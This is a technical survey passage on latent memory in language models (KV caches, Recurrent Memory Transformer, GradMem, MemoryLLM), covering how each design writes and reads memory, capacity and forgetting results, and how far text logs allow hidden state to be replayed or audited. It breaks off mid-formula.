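# Latent memory architectures that carry state across language-model episodes

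## Episodes, text logs and hidden state

Latent memory is information that a language model receives from an earlier computation as vectors (lists of numbers computed inside the model) rather than as text. Most language models carry nothing from one conversation to the next unless the surrounding software adds old text to the input. Researchers have built architectures that instead save vectors and load them later. Some save a few memory tokens, which are vectors that occupy positions in the input as words do. Others keep large pools of vectors inside the model's layers, store intermediate results of the attention mechanism, or update one fixed-size array at every token. People can't read these vectors as they would a transcript. How well a transcript of the model's inputs and outputs accounts for what is stored depends on how the architecture writes and reads the memory.

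### Tokens, attention and the key-value cache

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, given the text so far. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the next word after "So long and thanks for" is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The text that the model can use at one time is its context, which can be hundreds of thousands of words long.

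The model turns every token into a vector. Nearly all large models are transformers, networks of stacked layers in which each layer replaces the vector at each position with a new one that also draws on earlier positions. These intermediate vectors are the model's hidden states, and they depend on context, so the same word can have different hidden states in different sentences. In the transformer chapter of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) discuss the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". At the word "it", the pronoun could still refer to the chicken or the road, and the hidden state there might carry aspects of both. The word "tired" then shows that the pronoun refers to the chicken. The sentence never states this outright, but the model's later predictions can depend on that fact.

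Attention is the operation that moves information between positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, defined it in terms of queries, keys and values. At position i, a layer multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It compares the query with its own key and the key of every earlier position, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

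αᵢⱼ = softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), taken over all j ≤ i

outputᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

d is the number of entries in each key vector. The original transformer ran eight such operations in parallel in every layer, each with keys and values of 64 numbers.

A token's keys and values don't depend on later tokens, so they stay the same when text is added at the end. The system can therefore store them in a key-value cache, or KV cache. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes this cache as a transient memory that spares the model from recomputing the keys and values of all previous tokens at every step. The cache replaces the text when the model generates the next token, so a program that kept the cache and discarded the text could still continue the conversation.

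### The blank start, and two ways around it

Training sets a model's weights, and ordinary use does not change them. Everything specific to a conversation is in the context and the vectors computed from it. An episode is one bounded run of a model, such as a chat session or an agent's work on one task. When an episode ends, the serving system normally discards the working context, so the next one starts with only the model's weights. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (Jeong, 2026) gives a simple example in which a user tells the model "I like reading" in session 1 and asks it to name that interest in session 3. The model cannot recall it because nothing from session 1 survives.

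The common remedy is text memory. MemGPT and MemoryBank, two systems that Jeong cites, store and summarise passages in an external database and search it when a new question arrives. In the reading example, such a system might save the line "User likes reading" after session 1, find it in session 3 and put it in the prompt. An operator can read the line in the database and correct or delete it. The line is also in the session 3 prompt, so the record of that session shows where the answer came from.

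With latent memory, the program saves an array of numbers. Session 1 alters the array, and in session 3 the model computes its answer from the array and the question together. The word "reading" then appears in the output of session 3 without appearing anywhere in its input. Most such designs fit one pair of equations:

Sₜ = Write(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

yₜ = Read(xₜ, Sₜ₋₁)

At step t, the input is xₜ, the output is yₜ, and the stored state is Sₜ. Depending on the design, a step may be a token, a chunk of a document, a turn or a whole session. The model reads the state from before the current input, since it already has the current input. Jeong's equations take this form, but use the encoder's vectors in place of raw text. Reading and writing usually both need training. A frozen model has learned to attend to vectors computed from its current input, and Jeong argues that accumulating old vectors alongside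 them dilutes attention as the history grows.

The same equations describe text memory if S is a set of strings, so text and latent memory differ in what S contains. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts latent memories by origin: a separate module generates new vectors, the system reuses earlier activations unchanged (such as a raw KV cache), or it transforms existing states by pruning, merging or compressing them. This classification does not specify how long the vectors persist.

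### Segments are not episodes

Most of these architectures were designed to help a model process a document too long for its context, not to remember a user who returns in a later session. The model processes the document in chunks, called segments, and the state carries information from one segment to the next. Hu and colleagues label most entries in their survey's table of latent memories "working", meaning a limited scratchpad used within a single task or session. These include AutoCompressor, which condenses long documents into summary vectors, and Memorizing Transformers, which look up old keys and values. The exceptions include MemoryLLM and M+, which have persistent pools of memory tokens. Jeong, whose paper has six designs based on earlier methods, likewise says that none of those methods was meant to accumulate latent memory across sessions inside a frozen encoder–decoder model.

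The same equations apply whether S links segments or episodes. When t counts segments, S links one segment to the next, and it can also link episodes if somebody saves it to disk after the last segment and loads it before the first token of a new chat. Carrying state across episodes is in this sense a deployment choice. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) presents persistent memory as a generalisation of the KV cache to information that survives across sessions.

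However, a model may not be able to use a loaded state well. *AgentKVShift* (2026), a paper on reusing caches in agents, describes how a system encodes a memory once, when the agent first observes it, and retrieves it later under another query or dialogue history. The stored keys and values then differ from those the model would compute afresh, and the differences distort attention even when the memory is relevant. Good results on long documents are therefore weak evidence about recall between sessions, where the instructions and subject may change more than they do between segments of a novel.

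### Two questions about a stored state

A text log is the stored text of a model's inputs and outputs. It is complete if it includes all of that text, unaltered. Replay means running the same model over the complete log. For any latent memory, we can ask whether replay would recompute the state, and whether the log contains, in words, the information that the state holds.

Replay looks easy on paper. Writing out the update step by step gives

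Sₜ = Write(… Write(Write(S₀, x₁), x₂) …, xₜ)

where S₀ is the starting state. If the write operation is deterministic and every x is logged text, the state is a function of the starting state, the weights and the log. *FlashMem* (2026) expresses a common form of latent memory directly in this way, as M = G(τ), where τ is the agent's history of observations and actions. The random choice of output tokens does no harm here. The log records which token the program drew, and replay feeds in that token instead of drawing again.

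Information theory turns this into a bound. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The data processing inequality, in the form given by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, holds for any function t:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

The model's write procedure computes the state from the log, so the state cannot contain more information about the user than the log does.

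The weights need a place in this account, since they bring in knowledge from training. A user who mentions living beside the Rijksmuseum has not typed the word "Amsterdam", and the model can supply it. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves a version of the inequality that includes such a term. It concerns individual strings and measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces a string. If a program q computes z from the shortest description of x, then up to a constant

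I(z : y) ≤ I(x : y) + K(q)

where K(q) is the length of the shortest description of q. For a language model, q includes the weights, and K(q) can be very large. The sound conclusion is that a deterministic state adds no information to the log and the weights taken together (with the starting state, if it is not simply empty).

It would be a mistake to conclude that reading the log is enough. Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with encrypted messages. When the public key is known, a plain text and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict, because unlimited computation recovers either from the other. A human reader gets a great deal from the plain text and almost nothing from the encrypted one. Their alternative measure fixes a family V of predictors that the observer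 can actually run. Hᵥ(Y | X) is the lowest expected prediction loss that any member of V reaches when given X, Hᵥ(Y) is the lowest it reaches without X, and the usable information is the difference:

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

Processing can raise this quantity. If t is decryption, Iᵥ(t(X) → Y) is greater than Iᵥ(X → Y), which is close to zero. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play through self-play with no human data. The game rules and training algorithm can be described briefly, but the trained network contains strategies that no player could see just by reading the rules. The paper defines a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data, and shows that computation can increase it.

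A chat log is mostly plain text, so the gap between log and state should usually be far smaller than in the encryption case, but there can still be one. Suppose that the user who likes reading also asks, in session 1, why three English versions of a Lisbon poem differ, and objects to how each translator handled one verb. The state may now hold the inference that she reads Portuguese, and in a later session the model may quote a Portuguese line to her without translating it. This inference is unwritten content, which is information that the state holds and the model can use later, but that does not appear in words in the log. Replaying the log would reproduce the vectors exactly, but searching it for a statement about her languages would find nothing. An attentive reader might draw the same inference, but would be less likely to if it rested on remarks scattered across hundreds of sessions.

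A text log can also contain everything useful in the state even when replaying it won't reproduce the same numbers. This happens, for example, if the user has said only "I like reading" and the write operation adds a little random noise.

Replaying a log can confirm that a hidden state came from it, but this requires the model's weights and computing time, and the result is another array that nobody can read. An ordinary reviewer has to rely on the text. In their survey *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) rate external stores, such as text databases, strongest for provenance, permissions and deletion logs. They rate memory inside the model, where they group hidden states and KV caches with edited weights, weakest for auditability and deletion. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they follow from how the stores work. Hu and colleagues count the low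 readability of latent memory as a privacy advantage, though it lasts only as long as nobody can convert the hidden states back into text.

### Where replay fails

A text log most obviously stops determining the stored state when part of it is deleted or edited, as when a user removes a message, a retention rule deletes old turns, or a program replaces them with a summary. In a transformer that reads left to right, every hidden state after the removed passage may depend on it, so a cache saved earlier differs from the one that the shortened log would produce. *AgentKVShift* defines this difference at each layer as the keys computed under the present context minus the stored keys, and does the same for the values. The method aims to restore answer quality by recomputing a small fraction of the tokens, but an auditor can use the same subtraction to show that the edited log no longer determines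 what the system stored.

Some memories are built from inputs other than text. Hu and colleagues list memories that compress images, video or whole sequences of screen interactions into vectors. A log entry such as "user uploaded a photo" does not contain the information needed to regenerate a vector computed from the pixels. Keeping the image file makes replay possible, but the log still does not describe in words what the model extracted from the image.

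The update itself can also be random, for example when a write rule discards randomly chosen vectors to make room for new ones. Replay then needs the random seed as well as the text. Ordinary hardware causes a milder problem, because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order from run to run and round the results differently.

Computation that never passes through text is harder to recover from a log. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that do their intermediate reasoning in continuous vectors instead of written steps, and systems in which one agent passes vectors directly to another. If the reasoning steps are deterministic and belong to the same model, repeating the whole procedure recovers them, but feeding in only the logged tokens skips them. Vectors received from another agent cannot be recovered unless someone also kept that agent's weights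 and inputs.

Even a perfect text log can't be replayed to recover the original hidden states without the weights that produced them. If a provider retires a model version and keeps only the transcripts, a successor model run over the same text will compute different vectors.

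## Memory tokens passed from one segment to the next

The simplest latent memory is a short list of memory tokens in the model's input. The model processes them together with the words of one segment, and the surrounding program feeds the updated memory tokens back in with the next segment. *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev, 2022) describes such a design, usually shortened to RMT, and several later systems build on it. RMT changes only the model's input and output, without modifying the transformer itself.

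### One step of the Recurrent Memory Transformer

A transformer that reads from left to right has no single good place for memory tokens. At the start of a segment they come before the words and can't take anything in from them. At the end they can attend to every word, but no word can attend to them. RMT therefore puts the memory in both places. Let Xτ stand for the input vectors of segment τ, and Mτ for the m memory vectors that arrive with it. One step is then

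[Rτ ; Yτ ; Wτ] = Transformer([Mτ ; Xτ ; Mτ])

Mτ₊₁ = Wτ

The semicolons join the lists end to end. The first group is the read memory. Every ordinary token in the segment can attend to it, so information stored there from earlier segments can affect the model's predictions. The last group is the write memory, which attends to all the ordinary tokens and to the read memory. After the final layer, the model makes its predictions from Yτ, and the program carries only Wτ forward, placing it at both ends of the next segment. The vectors within a memory group can attend to each other in both directions, as the left-to-right rule applies only to ordinary tokens.

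Suppose a program splits a 1,500-token document into three segments of 500 tokens and uses ten memory vectors. The model processes 520 positions at a time. If the first segment gives a person's birthday and the third asks for it, the date can reach the third only through M₂ and M₃. The model has to write the date to memory in segment 1 and preserve it through segment 2, although nothing in segment 2 mentions it.

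Transformer-XL, an earlier design and the main comparison in the RMT paper, carries over hidden states from every layer instead of memory tokens. Each layer saves its inputs, which are the outputs of the layer below, for the last m positions and attends to them when it processes the next segment. A model with N layers therefore stores m × N vectors, while RMT stores m. With 16 layers and m = 10, Transformer-XL stores 160 vectors and RMT stores 10. In Transformer-XL, information also moves up one layer each time it crosses into a new segment, so the number of layers limits how far back it can come from. RMT doesn't have this limit because its memory passes through the whole network again with every segment. In practice, RMT is limited by how much the vectors can hold and how well the model has learned to update them.

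### Learning what to write

To improve what the model writes in segment 1, training has to connect that writing with a prediction error in segment 3. Backpropagation through time (BPTT) treats the repeated steps as one very deep network and passes the error signal backwards through it. If the signal goes back two segments, the gradient of the loss Lτ for the weights θ has three terms:

∂Lτ/∂θ + (∂Lτ/∂Mτ)(∂Mτ/∂θ) + (∂Lτ/∂Mτ)(∂Mτ/∂Mτ₋₁)(∂Mτ₋₁/∂θ)

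Each derivative with respect to θ covers only one segment's computation. The first term improves how the model uses the memory it received, and the other two improve what it wrote one and two segments earlier. Transformer-XL has only the first term because it blocks gradients between segments.

BPTT has to store the intermediate results of every step it goes back through. The survey *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024) also describes BPTT's best-known weakness, the vanishing gradient. Over a long chain of steps, the error signal becomes too weak to identify which early computation caused a late mistake. The usual compromise is to go back only a few steps. Bulatov and colleagues went back between zero and four segments. When they combined larger memories with longer chains, training became unstable and they ran out of GPU memory.

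RMT got better at predicting text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, when gradients crossed more segment boundaries during training. With segments of 50 tokens and ten memory vectors, perplexity (lower is better) was 30.69 when gradients crossed no boundaries, 27.95 when they crossed one, 26.62 for two and 26.25 for four. Most of the gain came from the first two boundaries. A model with no memory scored 39.05, so memory helped a good deal even when no gradient trained the model in what to write, presumably because it could still learn to read whatever the write vectors happened to contain.

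### Copying, retrieval and prediction

The clearest tests of memory are artificial tasks in which the answer depends on the whole input. In the copy task, the model receives a random string of characters and must output it twice. In the reverse task, it must output the string backwards. In associative retrieval, it receives four key-value pairs, then one of the keys, and must return the matching value. Bulatov and colleagues split these sequences into segments so that, when the model had to answer, part of the input was available only through memory. They gave RMT and Transformer-XL the same nominal memory size, equal to the segment length.

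With a single segment, RMT, Transformer-XL and an ordinary transformer without memory all copied and reversed sequences perfectly. With several segments, the ordinary transformer failed. Transformer-XL's accuracy per character fell by up to 0.2 as the number of segments rose to six, and with nine it was close to the ordinary transformer's. RMT kept solving both tasks, even though no gradients passed between segments in this experiment. On associative retrieval, RMT and Transformer-XL both did well with up to four segments, but with five RMT slipped slightly and Transformer-XL improved.

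In a harder version of the copy task, the researchers kept the memory at 60 vectors and the segments at 120 tokens while lengthening the string. Transformer-XL soon failed. RMT's accuracy began to decline only when the whole sequence was longer than 720 tokens. A sequence of that length contains 240 characters to remember and 480 to produce, so each memory vector was carrying about four characters. Beyond that length, RMT lost accuracy gradually, whereas a KV cache that drops its oldest entries loses those entries completely.

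Attention maps, which show how strongly each position attends to every other, give some idea of how RMT does this. In the copy task, the write vectors attend to the characters one after another, forming a diagonal line on the map. In the reverse task, the line runs the other way, so the model reverses the string as it writes it to memory. When the model produces its answer, the output positions attend to the read vectors in turn. In a third pattern, the write vectors attend to the read vectors and copy old contents forward, mostly when there are many segments. RMT also packed 12 characters into six vectors and recovered them all. These maps are unusually easy to interpret because the tasks consist of moving characters from place to place. They show which positions the model attended to, and would be much less informative about a memory that combined facts from several sentences.

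On ordinary text, RMT gets most of the benefit of memory from a few vectors. On WikiText-103 with 50-token segments, RMT with one memory vector reached a perplexity of 28.71, slightly better than the 28.98 of a Transformer-XL that stored 160 vectors. Going from one memory vector to five helped considerably, but going from five to 50 added little. With 150-token segments, the best result, 23.99, came from a model that used a Transformer-XL cache for recent text and RMT vectors for older material.

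The researchers also added ten memory vectors to existing pretrained models and fine-tuned them to detect extreme partisanship in news articles. RoBERTa, which normally processes about 500 tokens, had an F1 score of 94.87 with one segment and 98.11 with four. Adding memory tokens to a pretrained model is therefore practical, but the model needs further training to use them.

### Fifty million tokens and a few facts

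RMT's memory doesn't grow with the input, so its design allows it to process text of any length. *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (2024) tested a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on inputs of up to 11 million tokens. In *BABILong*, Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) developed the test into a benchmark of 20 tasks. Each example hides a few simple facts, such as "Mary traveled to the office", among the sentences of a book and asks a question like "Where is Mary?" Some tasks need two or three facts in the right order, and others need counting or simple deduction.

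The RMT in these tests had 16 memory vectors and segments of 512 tokens. The team trained it separately on each task, starting with one segment and increasing to 32, or about 16,000 tokens. It then kept high accuracy on inputs of up to 11.1 million tokens, over 600 times the longest training example. At that length, the model had updated its memory more than 21,000 times.

That is strong evidence of retention over many updates, but weak evidence of how much the memory can hold. The easiest task has between two and ten facts, only one of which matters, and everything else is padding. A model trained on this one task can also learn what to ignore. The benchmark's facts draw on a small vocabulary of names and objects, and the paper acknowledges that fine-tuned models can learn the particular words that distinguish facts from the background. A memory system for a returning user would have to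 select what to keep with no information about the questions to come. Results on inputs longer than those in training also varied across three training runs, and the paper's main comparison uses each model's best results. On the task with three relevant facts and up to 320 facts in all, Mamba, a model with a different and larger recurrent state, did better than RMT.

The Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer (ARMT) extends the range to 50 million tokens. It still produces memory tokens for every segment (ten in the BABILong tests), but according to *GradMem* (Kuratov, Kairov and colleagues, 2026), each layer writes them into its own matrix, which later segments query. The matrix works as a lookup table. Multiplying it by a key vector returns an approximation of the value stored under that key. The update rule compares this approximation with the new value and writes the difference, so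 a new entry can correct an old one instead of adding to it. These matrices give ARMT a much larger state than RMT's.

### Compressing a text once

A program can also run the write step once, over a document or a long prompt, and keep the resulting vectors for later use. These are usually called soft tokens, because they take the place of words in the input but can have any numerical values. The purpose is normally to save computation, because attending to 20 vectors takes less than attending to 500 words of instructions.

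Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) review several such methods in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. Gist tokens come from a language model fine-tuned with a special attention mask that forces it to condense a prompt into a few positions. They shorten prompts by a factor of up to 26 with only a minor loss in performance. The In-context Autoencoder (ICAE) uses a language model with a small trainable add-on to compress a text into vectors, and the same model in its original, frozen form to read them. Its effective compression is about fourfold. AutoCompressors are the closest to RMT. The whole model is trained over several segments, and it produces summary vectors for each segment that it reuses later. A program can store the summary vectors of many passages and retrieve only those relevant to a new question, which resembles a memory that outlives one session.

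Most of these methods lose some of the text. *Cramming 1568 Tokens* reports that the usual limit on compression is about ten to one if a model must be able to recover every word. Another method that the paper reviews reaches 480 to one, but quality drops substantially.

### How much one vector can hold

These ratios look low beside the size of the vectors. A vector with d entries of b bits each can distinguish at most 2^(d·b) cases, so the number of tokens L that it can specify, from a vocabulary of size |V|, has the bound

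L ≤ d · b / log₂|V|

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, uses input vectors with 4,096 entries and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. At 16 bits per entry, a single vector can store at most about 3,860 tokens.

To find out how much information a language model can use from one vector, Kuratov and colleagues optimised the vector directly instead of producing it with an encoder. They put a vector of random numbers in front of a text and adjusted it by gradient descent until the frozen model predicted the text from it. Each text required its own optimisation of up to 5,000 steps, which took 10 to 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU for the larger models and longer texts. Llama-3.1-8B could then reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens from one vector. A passage counted as reproduced if the model predicted 99% of its tokens correctly, given the vector and the correct preceding tokens,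 which allows about 15 errors in a passage of 1,568 tokens.

A language model can guess much of an ordinary book without help, and it may have seen the book in training, so the researchers controlled for both possibilities. The maximum was the same, 1,568 tokens, for fan fiction that appeared online after the models' release, so memorisation did not explain the result. The maximum fell to 792 tokens for random sequences of words, which a model can't predict from grammar or sense.

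The length of a text mattered less than how hard the text was for the model to predict. The paper measures this difficulty by cross-entropy, the number of bits the model would need to encode the text. One vector reduced cross-entropy by about 4,870 bits for books and about 4,540 for random words. The model reproduced a text in full if its total cross-entropy was below the model's limit, and for a longer text the vector removed roughly the same amount. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Pythia-160M, a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, recovered 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors.

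This result shows that a frozen model can read a very large amount from one vector, so storage size alone doesn't explain a poor memory. A small memory also doesn't guarantee privacy, since an operator who stores one vector per user can't assume from the file size that it contains none of the user's exact words. But the result doesn't show that a memory written in a single forward pass can hold anything like as much. RMT and the soft-token methods produce their vectors in one pass and can't check them afterwards, while the optimisation tested thousands of versions of each vector against the original text. It also measured success by whether the model could repeat the text, and the paper leaves open whether a model could use such a vector to answer questions about it.

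### Writing by gradient descent

GradMem, the subject of Kuratov and colleagues' 2026 paper, applies the same kind of optimisation but cuts it to five steps or fewer. Its memory is again a short list of vectors at the start of the input. To write a context C with tokens t₁ to t_N, GradMem measures how well the model can reconstruct C from the current memory M, and adjusts M to do better:

L(M; C) = − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | M, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

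Mₖ₊₁ = Mₖ − α ∇L(Mₖ; C)

α is the step size, and the weights don't change during writing. The loss is high wherever the model can't predict a token from the preceding text, so each step concentrates on the parts of C that are still missing from memory. The program then removes C, and the model has to answer a question from the memory alone.

A few writing steps are enough because training adjusts both the weights and the starting memory M₀ so that those steps produce a useful memory. Training must differentiate through the writing steps, and because each step already contains a gradient, this produces second-order terms. When the researchers left out these terms, accuracy with eight stored pairs and one writing step fell from 99.7% to 12.9%.

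The table compares the write rules on associative retrieval by the percentage of values that each model retrieved correctly. All the models had four layers, and RMT and GradMem each had eight memory vectors.

| Memory and write rule | 8 pairs | 16 pairs | 32 pairs | 64 pairs | 96 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMT, one forward pass | 100 | 45.5 | 44.3 | 19.3 | 12.9 |
| GradMem, one gradient step | 99.7 | 96.3 | 86.9 | 58.6 | 32.6 |
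| GradMem, five gradient steps | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 88.4 |
| ARMT, a matrix in every layer | 98.5 | 97.4 | 54.9 | 22.6 | 15.2 |
| Transformer with its full KV cache | 100 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.5 | 98.8 |

Having RMT process the same context several times brought no consistent improvement, because each pass replaced the memory instead of correcting it. RMT and GradMem used the same number and size of vectors, so the difference between them comes from how they write to memory. This supports the view that storage space did not limit RMT.

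GradMem's advantage over RMT is smaller on ordinary language. In one test, GPT-2 used 32 memory vectors to store a single sentence of about 40 tokens from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. It answered 64.2% of the questions with the sentence in view. From memory alone, it answered 42.6% with RMT and 54.9% with the version of GradMem that takes more steps. RMT lost a third of the answers despite having nearly one vector per token, whereas 32 vectors held 2,016 tokens in the capacity study. The models and tasks differ, but the gap is so wide that much of RMT's loss probably comes from writing to memory in one pass. On the bAbI stories that BABILong builds on, GradMem matched or beat RMT except in the task with the most facts. On WikiText-103, GradMem did no better than RMT, and ARMT did better than both.

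Gradient writing takes more compute than a forward pass, and training takes even more. Gradient writing makes most sense when many questions will follow about the same context, such as a user's history. However, the experiments tested questions asked immediately after writing one context, not a memory updated over many sessions.

### Replay, and what the words leave out

Anyone with the model and the complete text log can recompute an RMT memory, because the update involves no random choice. The log must also record where each segment ended, since moving a boundary changes which words the model processes together. The model has to process the segments again in order from the first, but this need not take long for a small model. Kuratov and colleagues report that their GPT-2 version of RMT processed a thousand inputs of a million tokens each in 315 minutes on one GPU, or about 19 seconds per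 input.

GradMem's memory can be recomputed too, if the operator has also recorded the step size and the number of steps. An operator may well change the number of steps, because the method often works better with more steps in use than it had in training. The vectors in the capacity study are harder to reproduce because each optimisation began from random numbers. When the researchers compressed the same 64-token passage from different starting points, the resulting vectors were often no more alike than vectors for different passages. Without the random seed, replay would give a vector that produces the same text but looks unrelated to the stored one.

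Nobody can compile a dictionary of memory tokens. An ordinary input vector corresponds to one entry in the vocabulary, but a memory token can take any value, and very different values can encode the same sentence. If a model learned to write its memory by reconstructing text, the same model can generate the text from that memory. A Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT) that has learned only to answer questions can't do this, so an outsider would need separate tools to decode its memory.

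Memory tokens may also hold intermediate results that were never part of the input. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, trained a small model on hard Sudoku puzzles. It solved 57.4% of them with eight memory tokens and 2.5% with none. The tokens served as a scratchpad for one puzzle and carried nothing to the next. In RMT, the same layers that do the model's intermediate work also produce the vectors passed to the next segment, and training rewards whatever content helps later predictions, whether or not it appears in the text.

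Even a simple inference can produce content that the input never states. In one BABILong example, the input says that Mary got the milk and, somewhere else, that she travelled to the hallway, but it never says that the milk is in the hallway. The question is where the milk is. An RMT that answers correctly may have carried both facts forward and combined them when the question came, or it may have inferred the milk's location while reading and stored only that. Both give the same answer, so an auditor can't tell from task accuracy which of them the memory contained.

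## Memory pools stored inside the model's layers

The Recurrent Memory Transformer adds a short list of memory tokens at the input only. *MEMORYLLM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) instead gives every layer of a language model its own large store. It adds 7,680 memory tokens to each of the 32 layers of Llama 2, an open model with seven billion weights. Together, these tokens form a memory pool of fixed size that persists from one text to the next. After training, the pool is updated whenever the surrounding program supplies new text to remember, while the model's weights stay fixed.

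Each memory token is a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same size as the model's hidden states. The pool therefore contains 32 × 7,680 × 4,096 numbers, or about 1.007 billion. The paper gives the total as 1.066 billion, which is probably a mistake. At 16 bits per number, one copy of the pool takes up about 2 GB, and a service that keeps its users' memories separate would need one copy per user.

### How the model reads and writes the pool

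When MemoryLLM generates text, every position in every layer can attend to all N memory tokens of that layer and to the text before it. The computation needed to read the memory grows in proportion to N.

Writing is cheaper because it involves only a small part of the pool. Wang and colleagues call it self-update, and it needs no gradients. Let K be the number of memory tokens that one update adds to each layer. In their main model K is 256, and a typical update stores a chunk of 512 text tokens. Each layer then does the following:

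1. It takes the last K memory tokens in its pool and puts them in front of the hidden states of the new text.
2. It processes the combined list as usual, so that the text can attend to those K tokens.
3. It passes the text's new hidden states up to the next layer, and keeps the last K vectors of its output as new memory tokens.
4. It deletes K randomly chosen tokens from the old pool, closes the gaps and adds the new tokens at the end.

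For a 512-token chunk, the new memory tokens are the hidden states at the last 256 positions. Information from the first half enters memory only if the second half has attended to it. The method breaks down with very short texts. In the Hugging Face model card for a later version, the developers tell users to write at least 16 tokens at a time because shorter inputs disturb the memory. A message such as "I like reading" would be too short to store by itself.

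Storing 512 text tokens as 256 memory tokens only halves the number of positions the model has to process, which reduces attention computation. The memory takes up far more storage than the text because each of the 32 layers keeps its own 256 vectors. These vectors contain about 33.6 million numbers in total, or 67 MB at 16 bits, for a passage that takes up roughly two kilobytes as text.

### Exponential forgetting

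Because each update deletes K of the N tokens in a layer at random, an old token survives one update with probability 1 − K/N. The expected share of a passage's tokens that remain after t further updates is

(1 − K/N)ᵗ

After N/K updates, the program has written as many new tokens as the pool can hold. The share that remains at that point is

(1 − K/N)^(N/K)

With x = N/K, this becomes (1 − 1/x)ˣ, which approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%, as x grows. With N = 7,680 and K = 256, x is 30, and the share is (29/30)³⁰ ≈ 36.2%. Of the 256 tokens a passage left in each layer, about 93 remain after 30 updates, during which the model processes about 15,000 more tokens of text. About 47 remain after 50 updates and nine after 100.

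The formula implies that an operator can slow forgetting by enlarging the pool or reducing K, but a larger pool takes more computation to read, and a smaller K compresses each passage into fewer vectors. Wang and colleagues tried both. Forgetting slowed as the pool grew from 2,560 to 5,120 to 7,680 tokens per layer. When they reduced K to 128, the model's accuracy on questions about a passage it had just stored fell from 46% to 34% on one dataset and from 39% to 25% on another.

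Yan, Mao and Guo (2026) point out in *MemDefrag* that each layer deletes vectors independently, so layer 5 may keep the vector for a word while layer 6 loses it. After one further update, only about a third of a passage's 256 positions survive in all 32 layers, since (29/30)³² ≈ 0.34. Each layer still has most of its tokens, but the layers increasingly hold tokens for different words.

### Why averaging failed

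A reviewer asked why the model deletes old memories at random instead of shrinking them a little at each update and adding the new ones on top. Wang and colleagues replied that they had tried combining old and new hidden states this way, and that it often damaged both, so that even the most recent passage could no longer be fully recovered. With random deletion, the newest passage is always complete because the program deletes old tokens before it adds new ones.

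They published no figures for the failed version, but the way attention works makes the result plausible. Suppose a question's query gives a score of 8 to the one memory token that contains the answer, and a score of 0 to the other 7,679. After the softmax, that token receives e⁸ / (e⁸ + 7,679), or 28% of the attention. In a simplified layer without normalisation, averaging the token with an unrelated one whose score is 0 lowers its score to 4 and its share of the attention to 0.7%. The averaged token therefore receives about a fortieth of the original attention, and half of its content comes from the unrelated token.

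If each update multiplies the old memory by 29/30, then after 30 updates every vector contains the passage at 36% strength, mixed with 30 later passages. If each update instead deletes one token in 30, 36% of the passage's vectors remain exactly as the model wrote them, and the model can still match its queries to them. A passage usually spreads a fact over several positions, so a few intact tokens may be enough to recover it.

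*IndexMem* (2026), a method for shrinking key-value caches, avoids summary tokens for similar reasons. Such tokens may collapse into a general average, and the softmax can amplify small mismatches. This objection applies to vectors that the model reads through ordinary attention. The Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer also adds many entries together in its matrices, but it learns to store and retrieve them in this form.

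### Training the model to use its pool

Llama 2's original training did not include memory tokens, so Wang and colleagues trained it further on web text from the C4 dataset for three days, using eight data-centre GPUs. All the further training used next-word prediction, with the text arranged in three ways.

The model learned to store new information by predicting the second part of a document after the first part was written to the pool. Ideally, the gradient would pass back through the write while the model used the whole pool, but that needs too much GPU memory. In half of the cases, therefore, the model saw only the newly written tokens and the gradient passed through the write. In the other half, it saw the full pool and the write received no gradient.

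To teach the model to combine several updates, the researchers divided a long document into many segments, wrote all but the last to the pool in order, and trained the model to predict the last one. To reduce forgetting, they wrote most of one document to the pool, then text from other documents, and then trained the model to predict the ending of the first. The model could do well only by finding tokens that had been in the pool for some time. Both methods ran the writes without gradients, so they mainly trained the model to read from the pool.

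The program also kept the training text in the pool after each step instead of starting with an empty one, so the model learned to work with a pool that had already been updated many times.

The model answered questions most accurately when every layer held memory tokens. Immediately after one update, this full design scored 46% on NaturalQA, a set of questions people had typed into Google, and 39% on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. With memory in only the upper half of the layers, accuracy was 39% and 22%. With memory in only one layer, the model did hardly better than with no stored passage.

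### Retention, editing and 650,000 updates

The retention test stores a passage, writes unrelated passages over it and then asks a question about the first one. Wang and colleagues compared the results with a simple prediction. Let a₁ be the accuracy immediately after the passage enters the pool and a₀ the accuracy of a model that never received it. If the benefit of the passage shrinks at the same rate as its tokens, then after a total of t updates it is

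(a₁ − a₀) × ((N − K)/N)^(t−1)

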